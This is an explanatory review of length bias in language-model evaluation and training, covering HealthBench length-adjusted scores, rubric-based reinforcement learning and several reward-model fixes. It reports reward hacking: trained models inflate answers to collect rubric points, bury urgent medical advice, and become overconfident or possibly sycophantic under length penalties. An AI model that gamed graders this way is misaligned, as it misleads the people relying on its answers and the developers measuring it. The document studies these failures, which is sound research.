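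Agreement with human votes is also weaker evidence for the correction than it seems. The Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues used was not adjusted for length, since style control did not yet exist. If voters favor long answers, a score that removed the effect of length entirely should disagree with them somewhat. The higher correlation may mean that AlpacaEval's judge had favored length more than voters did, and that the correction brought its bias closer to theirs. Comparing controlled scores with the style-controlled Arena ranking would remove this mismatch but would not be an independent test, because both regressions make similar assumptions. The correlation also covers models of very different ability, from weak open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, so most reasonable tests would rank them in roughly the same order.

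### Errors in answers of equal length

The main limitation is that equalizing length does not check whether an answer is correct. The regression uses only the lengths, the identities of the models and instructions, and the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses an invented statistic, the correction starts from a wrong verdict. Setting the length term to zero can remove an average advantage that long answers gained from missed errors, but it cannot identify those errors.

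Judges can still make serious mistakes when answers are equally long. For two answers of about 100 words, the crowd ratings that Wu and Aji collected imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major factual errors only 59% of the time. The expert ratings imply 83%, so the quality of the judge mattered far more here than any adjustment for length could.

*Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between judge models' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. Two models with the same length-controlled win rate can therefore make very different numbers of mistakes. Counting those mistakes requires checking the claims in the models' answers against a reliable source.

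## Length adjustment in rubric-graded tests

In a rubric-graded test, the grader, usually a judge model, checks the answer against each criterion on a list for the question instead of giving one overall verdict. This leaves less room for a vague impression that a long answer is thorough. But a long answer can still gain an unearned advantage, even if the grader has no preference for length, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion.

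The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, a paper that uses the test, sets out the scoring formula:

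score = points of all the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points available

The overall result is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 100.

### Why a checklist favors length

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The table applies an invented rubric to a short answer and a long one.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
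|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks how old the baby is | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +5 | No | Yes |
| Warns against aspirin | +5 | No | Yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | +5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a cold bath | −5 | No | No |
| Score | | 15/30 = 50% | 20/30 = 67% |

The long answer scores higher even though it leaves out the most important advice. Another 500 words about vaccines would not change its score, because no criterion penalizes irrelevant material. Even without access to the physicians' list, a model can therefore raise its score by mentioning everything that might be on it, as long as it avoids the few things that carry negative points.

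### The length-adjusted score

OpenAI began reporting length-adjusted HealthBench scores in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making a model more useful or safer. The adjustment is

adjusted score = raw score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the number of characters in the final answer, not counting the model's reasoning. An answer of 2,000 characters (roughly 330 words) keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. The penalty k differs between versions of the test:

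| Version | Points per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional, 525 conversations on clinicians' tasks | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on | 0.20 |

OpenAI estimated these penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores rose with length, assuming a linear relationship. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional, the adjustment applies to each answer's score before averaging, and only the final average is limited to the reporting range.

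GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw HealthBench score of 55.6. Its responses averaged 1,764 characters, 236 under the reference length, so it gained 2.99 × 236 / 500 = 1.4 points, for an adjusted score of 57.0. GPT-5.1's responses averaged 4,222 characters, and it lost 13.3 points. The table gives these and other results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the company's later GPT-6 Astra system card (2026), which kept the same penalties.

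| Model | HealthBench: raw | Characters | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

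GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score in the table and the lowest adjusted one. GPT-6 Astra scores six points below GPT-5 before the adjustment and slightly above it after. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to the point where noise hides further progress. It recommends the Professional version, on which GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by a wide margin with or without the adjustment.

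Anthropic used the same method in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The adjustment lowered the model's score from 67.1 to 57.8 on HealthBench and from 73.4 to 59.8 on HealthBench Professional. Solving the formula for length gives an average answer of about 3,600 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on HealthBench Professional. These scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because Anthropic used its own model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the grader.

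The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, uses one grader, GPT-5-mini, to compare several models, all of which answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Hard: raw | Hard: adjusted | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
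| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (KMed's starting point) | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

Adjusting for length moves KMed-31B from first place to third on HealthBench Hard and shrinks its improvement over its starting model from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5 after the adjustment.

### A fixed price compared with a regression

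AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the effect of length separately for each model, then removes that effect. OpenAI's adjustment instead penalizes length at a rate fixed in advance and shared by all models. Anyone can check the adjustment with a calculator, and it still works when a model's answers are all about the same length, which would give a regression little variation from which to estimate the effect.

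On HealthBench, the fixed penalty is 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, so longer responses raise a model's adjusted score only if they earn more than that. The penalty reflects how much extra text usually raised the OpenAI models' scores when their verbosity setting was turned up. Because that text included useful detail as well as padding, the adjusted score doesn't isolate length bias, and neither does the regression.

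The size of the penalty may be wrong for other models or graders. If a grader gives credit more readily than the one OpenAI used, extra text raises scores more and the penalty is too small. Making the penalty grow linearly with length is also questionable, because a rubric has a limited number of criteria and the benefit of writing more must eventually run out. The penalty therefore probably overcorrects for very long answers.

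The formula gives very short answers a large bonus. A blank answer gains 12.0 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. If its raw score were zero, it would finish less than three points behind Gemma 4 31B on HealthBench Hard. It might score lower in practice, since some rubrics may deduct points for omissions, but capping the bonus would still be sensible.

The reference length of 2,000 characters matters much less than the size of the penalty. Raising it to 3,000 would add the same 6.0 points to every model's HealthBench score and leave the ranking unchanged.

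### Whether a flat penalty is fair to detailed answers

Some safe answers have to be long. A clinician who asks for a plan to taper a drug needs doses, intervals and warning signs, while someone with crushing chest pain needs to know to call an ambulance, yet the same length penalty applies to both answers.

The length penalty rarely discourages detail that the physicians asked for. In the fever example, meeting a 5-point criterion raises the score by 16.7 points, far more than the 2.99 points that the penalty subtracts for 500 characters. Adding a 500-character passage therefore raises the expected score whenever it has more than an 18% chance of meeting such a criterion. Useful detail that the rubric omits, such as a warning about an uncommon drug interaction, lowers the score because it adds length without earning points.

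A model can also write less on simple questions and more on complicated ones. If it writes 500 characters in half the conversations and 3,500 in the other half, its average is 2,000 and it loses nothing overall. The flat penalty is therefore fairer to a model that adapts its length to the question than it first appears. It is less fair when every task in a test needs a long answer. OpenAI's lower penalty rate for HealthBench Professional partly allows for this, but all five of its models in the table above still average more than 3,000 characters on that test and lose points.

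The effect of length depends heavily on the criteria. On the Consensus version, GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,171 characters, but the adjustment lowered its score only from 95.8 to 95.0. Extra text raises scores little on this version, perhaps because the models already meet nearly all the criteria.

### Wrong statements

Like a length-controlled win rate, the adjusted score does not measure accuracy. A rubric can deduct points for a false statement only if one of its criteria covers that mistake. Two answers that have the same length and meet the same criteria get the same adjusted score, even if one also gives a wrong dose that the rubric doesn't cover.

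Shorter answers may contain fewer errors because they make fewer claims. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each answer.

### Rubric rewards in training

The incentive to write more is stronger when developers use rubric scores as the training reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Its answers grew longer, made more claims and became more complete, but they also became less accurate, concise and relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the rubric weight in this work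 rewarded the presence of some content.

Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. A general preference for long answers cannot explain this, because the judges without rubrics mostly chose the model that wrote less. The rubrics seem to have created the preference for the trained model. But the evidence linking length to lower quality is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge.

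Grading mistakes made the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger judges to check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited when it supplied the medical rewards. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. One common mistake was to give credit for mentioning the right topic when the response didn't make the specific claim required.

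How a grader combines the criteria also affects answer length. In an experiment in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, one version of the model earned points for each criterion separately. For the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Separate scoring made answers about twice as long. It raised the raw score on HealthBench Hard (56.2 against 50.5) but greatly lowered the length-adjusted score (3.8 against 31.9). The NAVER researchers suggest that a single score stops rising once meeting further criteria no longer changes the grader's opinion, while separate scoring keeps rewarding each addition.

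*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's answers became four times as long after researchers trained it with separately scored medical criteria. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physician-consensus criteria, which cover the most important advice and which the researchers had kept out of training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

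Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see what would raise or lower the reward. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% barely changed the consensus score. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so a larger cut might have helped. But the result suggests that length was mostly a symptom of a reward that let minor points make up for a missing decision.

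The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. In the fever example, a model that asked the baby's age but didn't mention urgent care would earn nothing for asking if the two criteria were in the same group. The remedy raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the ordinary score to 35.0. The reply about the fever shrank to 5,300 characters and met both consensus criteria. The consensus score was still well below the untrained model's, and a judge model, not clinicians, did the grading.

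Separate scoring did not cause harm in every domain. When the same researchers trained models on writing tasks, two judge models that used no rubrics almost always preferred the trained model's texts, though in medicine both preferred the untrained model's.

Ordinary rubric rewards measure recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and factually correct. With the new reward, answers became shorter but covered about as much of the rubric. On HealthBench, the trained model's win rate against its starting model was 22.1% with the ordinary reward and 74.1% with the new one. Unlike a per-character penalty, the new reward can penalize an invented statistic without penalizing a needed warning of the same length, provided that the grader recognizes the statistic as false.

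## Removing length bias during training and the side effects

To shorten a model's answers, developers have to change what training rewards, because correcting a test score for length affects only the evaluation. They can teach the reward model to ignore length, adjust its scores afterwards, add a length term to direct preference optimization (DPO), or penalize length during reinforcement learning. Most published fixes shorten answers, and many also raise length-controlled win rates. But few of their developers checked what else changed in the model. In one 2026 experiment, a simple length penalty made a model less accurate and more confident.

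### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together and let the smaller one absorb the length bias. The main model has 7 billion parameters and the small one 560 million. The small model also learns at a higher rate, and the researchers add random noise to its input, so it can pick up little beyond simple patterns such as length. Training fits only the combined score to the raters' choices:

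combined score ∝ main model's score × small model's score

The two scores add together on a logarithmic scale. After training, the researchers discard the small model and use the main one alone as the reward.

Suppose, to simplify, that the two models' scores are added together and that the small model scores a longer answer 2 points above a shorter one. Before the main model contributes anything, the combined model gives the longer answer an 88% probability of being chosen and the shorter answer 12%. The main model therefore has little left to learn when the rater chose the longer answer. A choice of the shorter answer changes the main model about seven times as much, because the main model has to learn something other than length that explains it.

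According to Lamparth and colleagues, who reviewed the results, human judges preferred the policy trained this way to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Its answers were also shorter. But the method doesn't make the small model learn length specifically, so it may learn any easily detected pattern, including some that raters were right to care about.

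ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets length directly by giving one reward model two output layers. The model is trained so that one layer's score correlates with length and the other's does not, and only the second score is used as the reward. This brought the correlation with length close to zero on preference data, with little loss of accuracy. At the same answer length, policies trained with ODIN also scored better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

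Later teams had less success with ODIN. In a test by Bu and colleagues, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, though its answers were a fifth shorter. Separating length this way, like balancing the data, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues therefore kept the length score and weighted it according to the prompt. Their policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens instead of 261.

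A correlation of zero also doesn't guarantee that length has no effect. If a reward rises with length up to a point and falls after it, the correlation can be zero even though length matters at every point. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* deals with this by training a small network to predict the reward from length alone, with a curve of any shape. The reward model then learns from

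loss = preference loss + |correlation between its reward and the network's prediction|

The reward model and the network take turns every eight training steps, so that the network can find any remaining dependence on length. Before the correction, the reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token that suited short answers would therefore be too harsh on long ones.

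The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns show how often each model agreed with raters. For the last two columns, each reward model labeled 8,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a policy on those labels with DPO.

| Reward model | Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | When they chose the shorter | All pairs | Policy's length-controlled win rate | Average answer (tokens) |
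|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 174 |

Bias fitting narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair the most, and the policy trained with it wrote the shortest answers and had the highest win rate. The researchers attribute the seven-point drop in the first column to the reward model, which can no longer use length as a shortcut. That probably explains most of the drop, but raters sometimes choose a longer answer because it is better, and a reward model that disagrees with them more often will get some of those cases wrong.

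### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they average the scores of answers of similar length. The corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

(score of A − score of B) − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

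Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and scores 2.0, while answer B has 1,000 characters and scores 1.7. If answers of those lengths score 1.6 and 1.0 on average, A should lead by 0.6 on length alone. It leads by only 0.3, so correcting for length puts B ahead by 0.3.

The full version replaces the plain averages with a locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the answers closest to that length the most weight. It needs no training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single processor. It raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The effect on individual models ranged from −1.0 to +9.2 points. A much simpler method, subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character, gave an average gain of 2.18 points, about 70% as much.

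The method assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to its true quality. Like a length-controlled win rate, it can therefore remove the benefit of useful detail along with the bias.

### A length term in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model)

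Training increases this reward for chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a term for the difference in length:

loss = −log σ(lead of the chosen answer in implicit reward + α × (length of the chosen answer − length of the rejected one))

When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the choice, so the policy learns less from it. This is the same idea as Shen and colleagues', but with a fixed formula instead of a small model. In theory, the trained policy is the one RLHF would produce with α subtracted from the reward for every token.

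The length term shortened answers, but its effect on quality was mixed. Lamparth and colleagues point to a test on summaries of Reddit posts in which the term, at two different strengths, lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With other settings, and in a chat task, the changes were small enough to be noise.

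### Penalties during reinforcement learning

The most direct fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R′ = R − λ × length

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* explains why subtracting a length penalty from the reward can go wrong with GRPO, which divides differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. Suppose that four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and are equally bad. Only the penalty distinguishes their rewards, so after the division the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, however small the penalty's weight λ is. The policy can thus always raise its reward by writing less, even when it is learning nothing about quality. In the researchers' tests, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

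Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies instead:

R′ = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A poor answer with a reward of 0.3 cannot get more than 0.3 however short it is, while an excellent one with a reward of 0.9 still gets 0.54 at twice the average length. Because the formula compares each answer's length with the group's average, a long answer to a hard question avoids a severe penalty if the other attempts are also long.

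The researchers use the largest α that would almost never give a negative advantage to an average-length answer with the highest reward in its group. They do this so that training doesn't discourage good answers of ordinary length.

The table shows results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts. The number of tokens in the average answer is in parentheses.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with rescaling |
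|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

Qwen3-8B improved slightly more with rescaling than without it, and its answers stayed the same length instead of doubling. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GRPO with rescaling raised it to 44.1. On the MATH500 math test, GRPO with rescaling scored 88.7% with about 2,400 tokens per problem, against 87.2% and about 5,800 for ordinary GRPO. Another method, which subtracts a penalty only from correct answers, used about 1,300 tokens but scored 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the penalty's strength.

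These are the best results of any fix described here, but the formula protects quality less than the researchers suggest. They describe the pressure to be brief as weak while rewards are low, which is true when a poor answer competes with good ones. But if all the answers in a group are equally poor, GRPO's division scales up the effect of differences in length, as it does with a subtracted penalty, unless the rewards are exactly zero. The chat benchmarks also measured only overall preference, so they don't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

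### The gap between checking a fix and training on it

Developers usually check a fix for length bias on a fixed collection of answers. They might measure how steeply the reward rises with length in that collection, subtract that slope times the length from every score, and confirm that the scores no longer rise with length. This check is bound to succeed because it uses the same answers from which the slope was measured. But the trained policy will write different answers, in which length, quality and other features may be related differently. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

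Park and colleagues found that in ordinary DPO, the implicit reward was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data, but the correlation was substantial on answers the trained policy had written. Even with the length term, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings.

A policy that can no longer earn reward by writing more may also start exploiting the reward model's other biases, such as those toward confident wording, agreement with the user and formatting. Removing the bonus for length leaves these biases in place. To classify the possible outcomes, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original, and check whether true quality changed and whether any other bias shifted.

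| True quality | No other bias shifts | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same method can belong in different cells depending on the data the developer used to estimate the bias. A length correction fitted to human choices may behave differently from one fitted to a judge model's choices.

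### Why scores on fixed data cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, substitution and overcorrection can produce exactly the same scores on the checking data, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

The proof uses an artificial case in which each answer has three features that follow bell curves: length, a second bias and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the fix removes length. In the data used to check the fix, the three features are unrelated, so the fix seems to affect nothing else. Only the starting model varies, and in some starting models, longer answers also tend to be better or worse, or to have more of the second bias.

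RLHF shifts the average of each feature by an amount that depends on what the reward favors and on how the features vary together. With the bonus for length gone, any feature correlated with length loses the part of its shift that came from that bonus:

change in a feature = −(its correlation with length in the starting model) / β

The table applies this to four starting models, where δ is a small positive number.

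| Correlation of length with the second bias | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | δ | −0.5/β | −δ/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the fix and the checking data are identical in all four rows, so any score that depends only on them is also identical, even though the outcomes differ. Adding more test questions or more kinds of bias to the checking data would not change this. In the last row, if the model's longer answers really are better, removing the bonus for length makes its answers worse.

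The term "substitution" is a little misleading because it suggests that one bias replaces another, but in the third row the second bias falls. The definition counts a shift in either direction. If the sign of the correlation were reversed, the second bias would rise and the proof would still hold.

The proof also shows that scores on fixed data can mislead, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimized policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Such scores are useful evidence about a reward model, but they leave much of the variation in results unexplained.

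Scores based on rankings also don't measure changes in the scale of the rewards. If a fix for length bias halves every reward, each answer keeps its rank and ranking accuracy doesn't change. But the penalty for drifting from the starting model then counts twice as much relative to the reward, so training produces a different policy.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with GRPO and one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ.

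They then tested the models on two sets of factual questions, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the open-ended trivia set TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The AUC measures how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
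| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At full strength, the penalty shortened answers by 17%. MMLU accuracy didn't change, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while the models became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence changed in the same directions, but the changes were too small to be statistically reliable.

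Lamparth and colleagues consider this a harmful substitution, in which confidence takes the place of length. Their explanation is that reward models tend to score confident statements higher than hedged ones, and that hedges add words. At λ = 8, a ten-token remark such as "though I am not completely sure about this" lowers the reward by 0.8 points. A policy penalized for length would drop such remarks first, since the reward model never rewarded them.

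This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss of accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Confidence rose by only four. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favored confident answers from these policies. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy if the grader marked them wrong, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely.

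The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The study used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and it capped answers at 256 tokens. Larger models may respond differently.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that used the same kind of length penalty with other models and found that the policy became too cautious rather than overconfident, and refused too often. In both cases the policy developed a new fault after developers penalized length, but the faults differed, which makes them hard to predict.

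Length was also correlated with sycophancy in 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict in which other users judged them to be at fault. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Shortening answers could therefore encourage sycophancy, but the correlation doesn't establish that it does. In the training experiment, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often models abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

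### Tests of two published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues tested two fixes on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. The fixes were Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes length information from inside the reward model. For each AlpacaEval prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best one before and after each fix.

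Across all prompts, calibration lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model picking an answer only has to compare answers to the same prompt. The table shows the correlation among those answers, and how often the answer picked after calibration beat the one picked before it, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After internal correction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, internal correction |
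|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and three depended on length more than before. This is likely because some prompts get answers that are both longer and higher-scoring, so the reward rises more steeply with length across prompts than within one. Calibration subtracts the steeper slope everywhere, which overcorrects when comparing answers to the same prompt. On math problems, the remaining bias instead favored longer solutions, and the rate at which the Allen Institute's model picked correct solutions fell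 from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The internal correction improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of the Allen Institute's model. Fein and Lamparth worked on both that correction and this comparison, so a test by another team would be welcome. Calibration also had only small effects on win rates, and the researchers used the same setting for all five models. Huang and colleagues had reported much better results from training policies on calibrated rewards, with length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected rewards. Calibration may therefore work well for some combinations of reward model and policy and badly for others, but the correlation across all prompts does not show which.

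### What developers have checked

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, most of them about length. For five, they found evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these, the calibration and the internal correction, the evidence comes from their own tests. Another twelve, including ODIN, bias fitting and Shen and colleagues' method, reported better answers from the corrected policy but did not measure enough other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the fix's effect on the quality of the policy's answers or did not separate it from other changes.

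None of the 30 measured how confident the corrected policy's answers were. The fixes may still have worked, but a problem like the one in the TriviaQA experiment could have gone unnoticed, particularly since MMLU alone would not have revealed it there either.

The proposed remedy is to test the policy as well as the reward model. Developers should use the corrected reward in a short training run or to pick the best of many answers, then measure the quality of the results and any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat this with at least two unrelated starting models, because the proof shows the starting model can determine the outcome. They should also report how much the fix changed the spread of the reward scores.

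If quality falls after a length-bias correction, developers can try weaker versions of it. An improvement would mean the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful along with the bias.

A second proof shows that measuring quality and the other biases on the policy's own answers is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. They are hard to obtain in practice. Trivia questions have known answers, but developers use reward models mainly for requests without known answers, and a judge model with the same biases as the reward model would score the same faults favorably. The test also covers only the biases on the developer's list. Because it compares averages, it could miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and more cautious on easy ones.

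### What a shorter wrong answer means for a reader

A shorter answer gives a reader less to check. If a length penalty removed only padding and unneeded claims, it should make the remaining errors easier to find.

The TriviaQA experiment suggests a less favorable trade. Out of 100 questions, the model gave 44 wrong answers without the penalty and 59 with it. A reader who caught half of the 44 errors would miss 22. To miss no more than 22 of the 59, the reader would have to catch 63% of them.

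The model's stated confidence would also be a worse guide to which answers to check. With the penalty, a wrong answer had lower stated confidence than a right one 65% of the time, down from 72%. If the penalty also removes hedges from ordinary replies, readers may not think to check at all. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most errors.

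Short answers can also leave out reasoning that would have revealed a mistake. In Wen and colleagues' study, self-contradictory arguments sometimes exposed wrong answers. But Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer less when its explanation is shorter, which could partly offset the effect of a confident tone.

Nobody has measured the net effect, because Lamparth and colleagues' experiment had no human readers. It also recorded the probability that a model stated when asked, which may not match how confident its ordinary answers sound. One easy precaution would be to exclude expressions of doubt from a length penalty's word count, although a policy might then learn to hedge everything.
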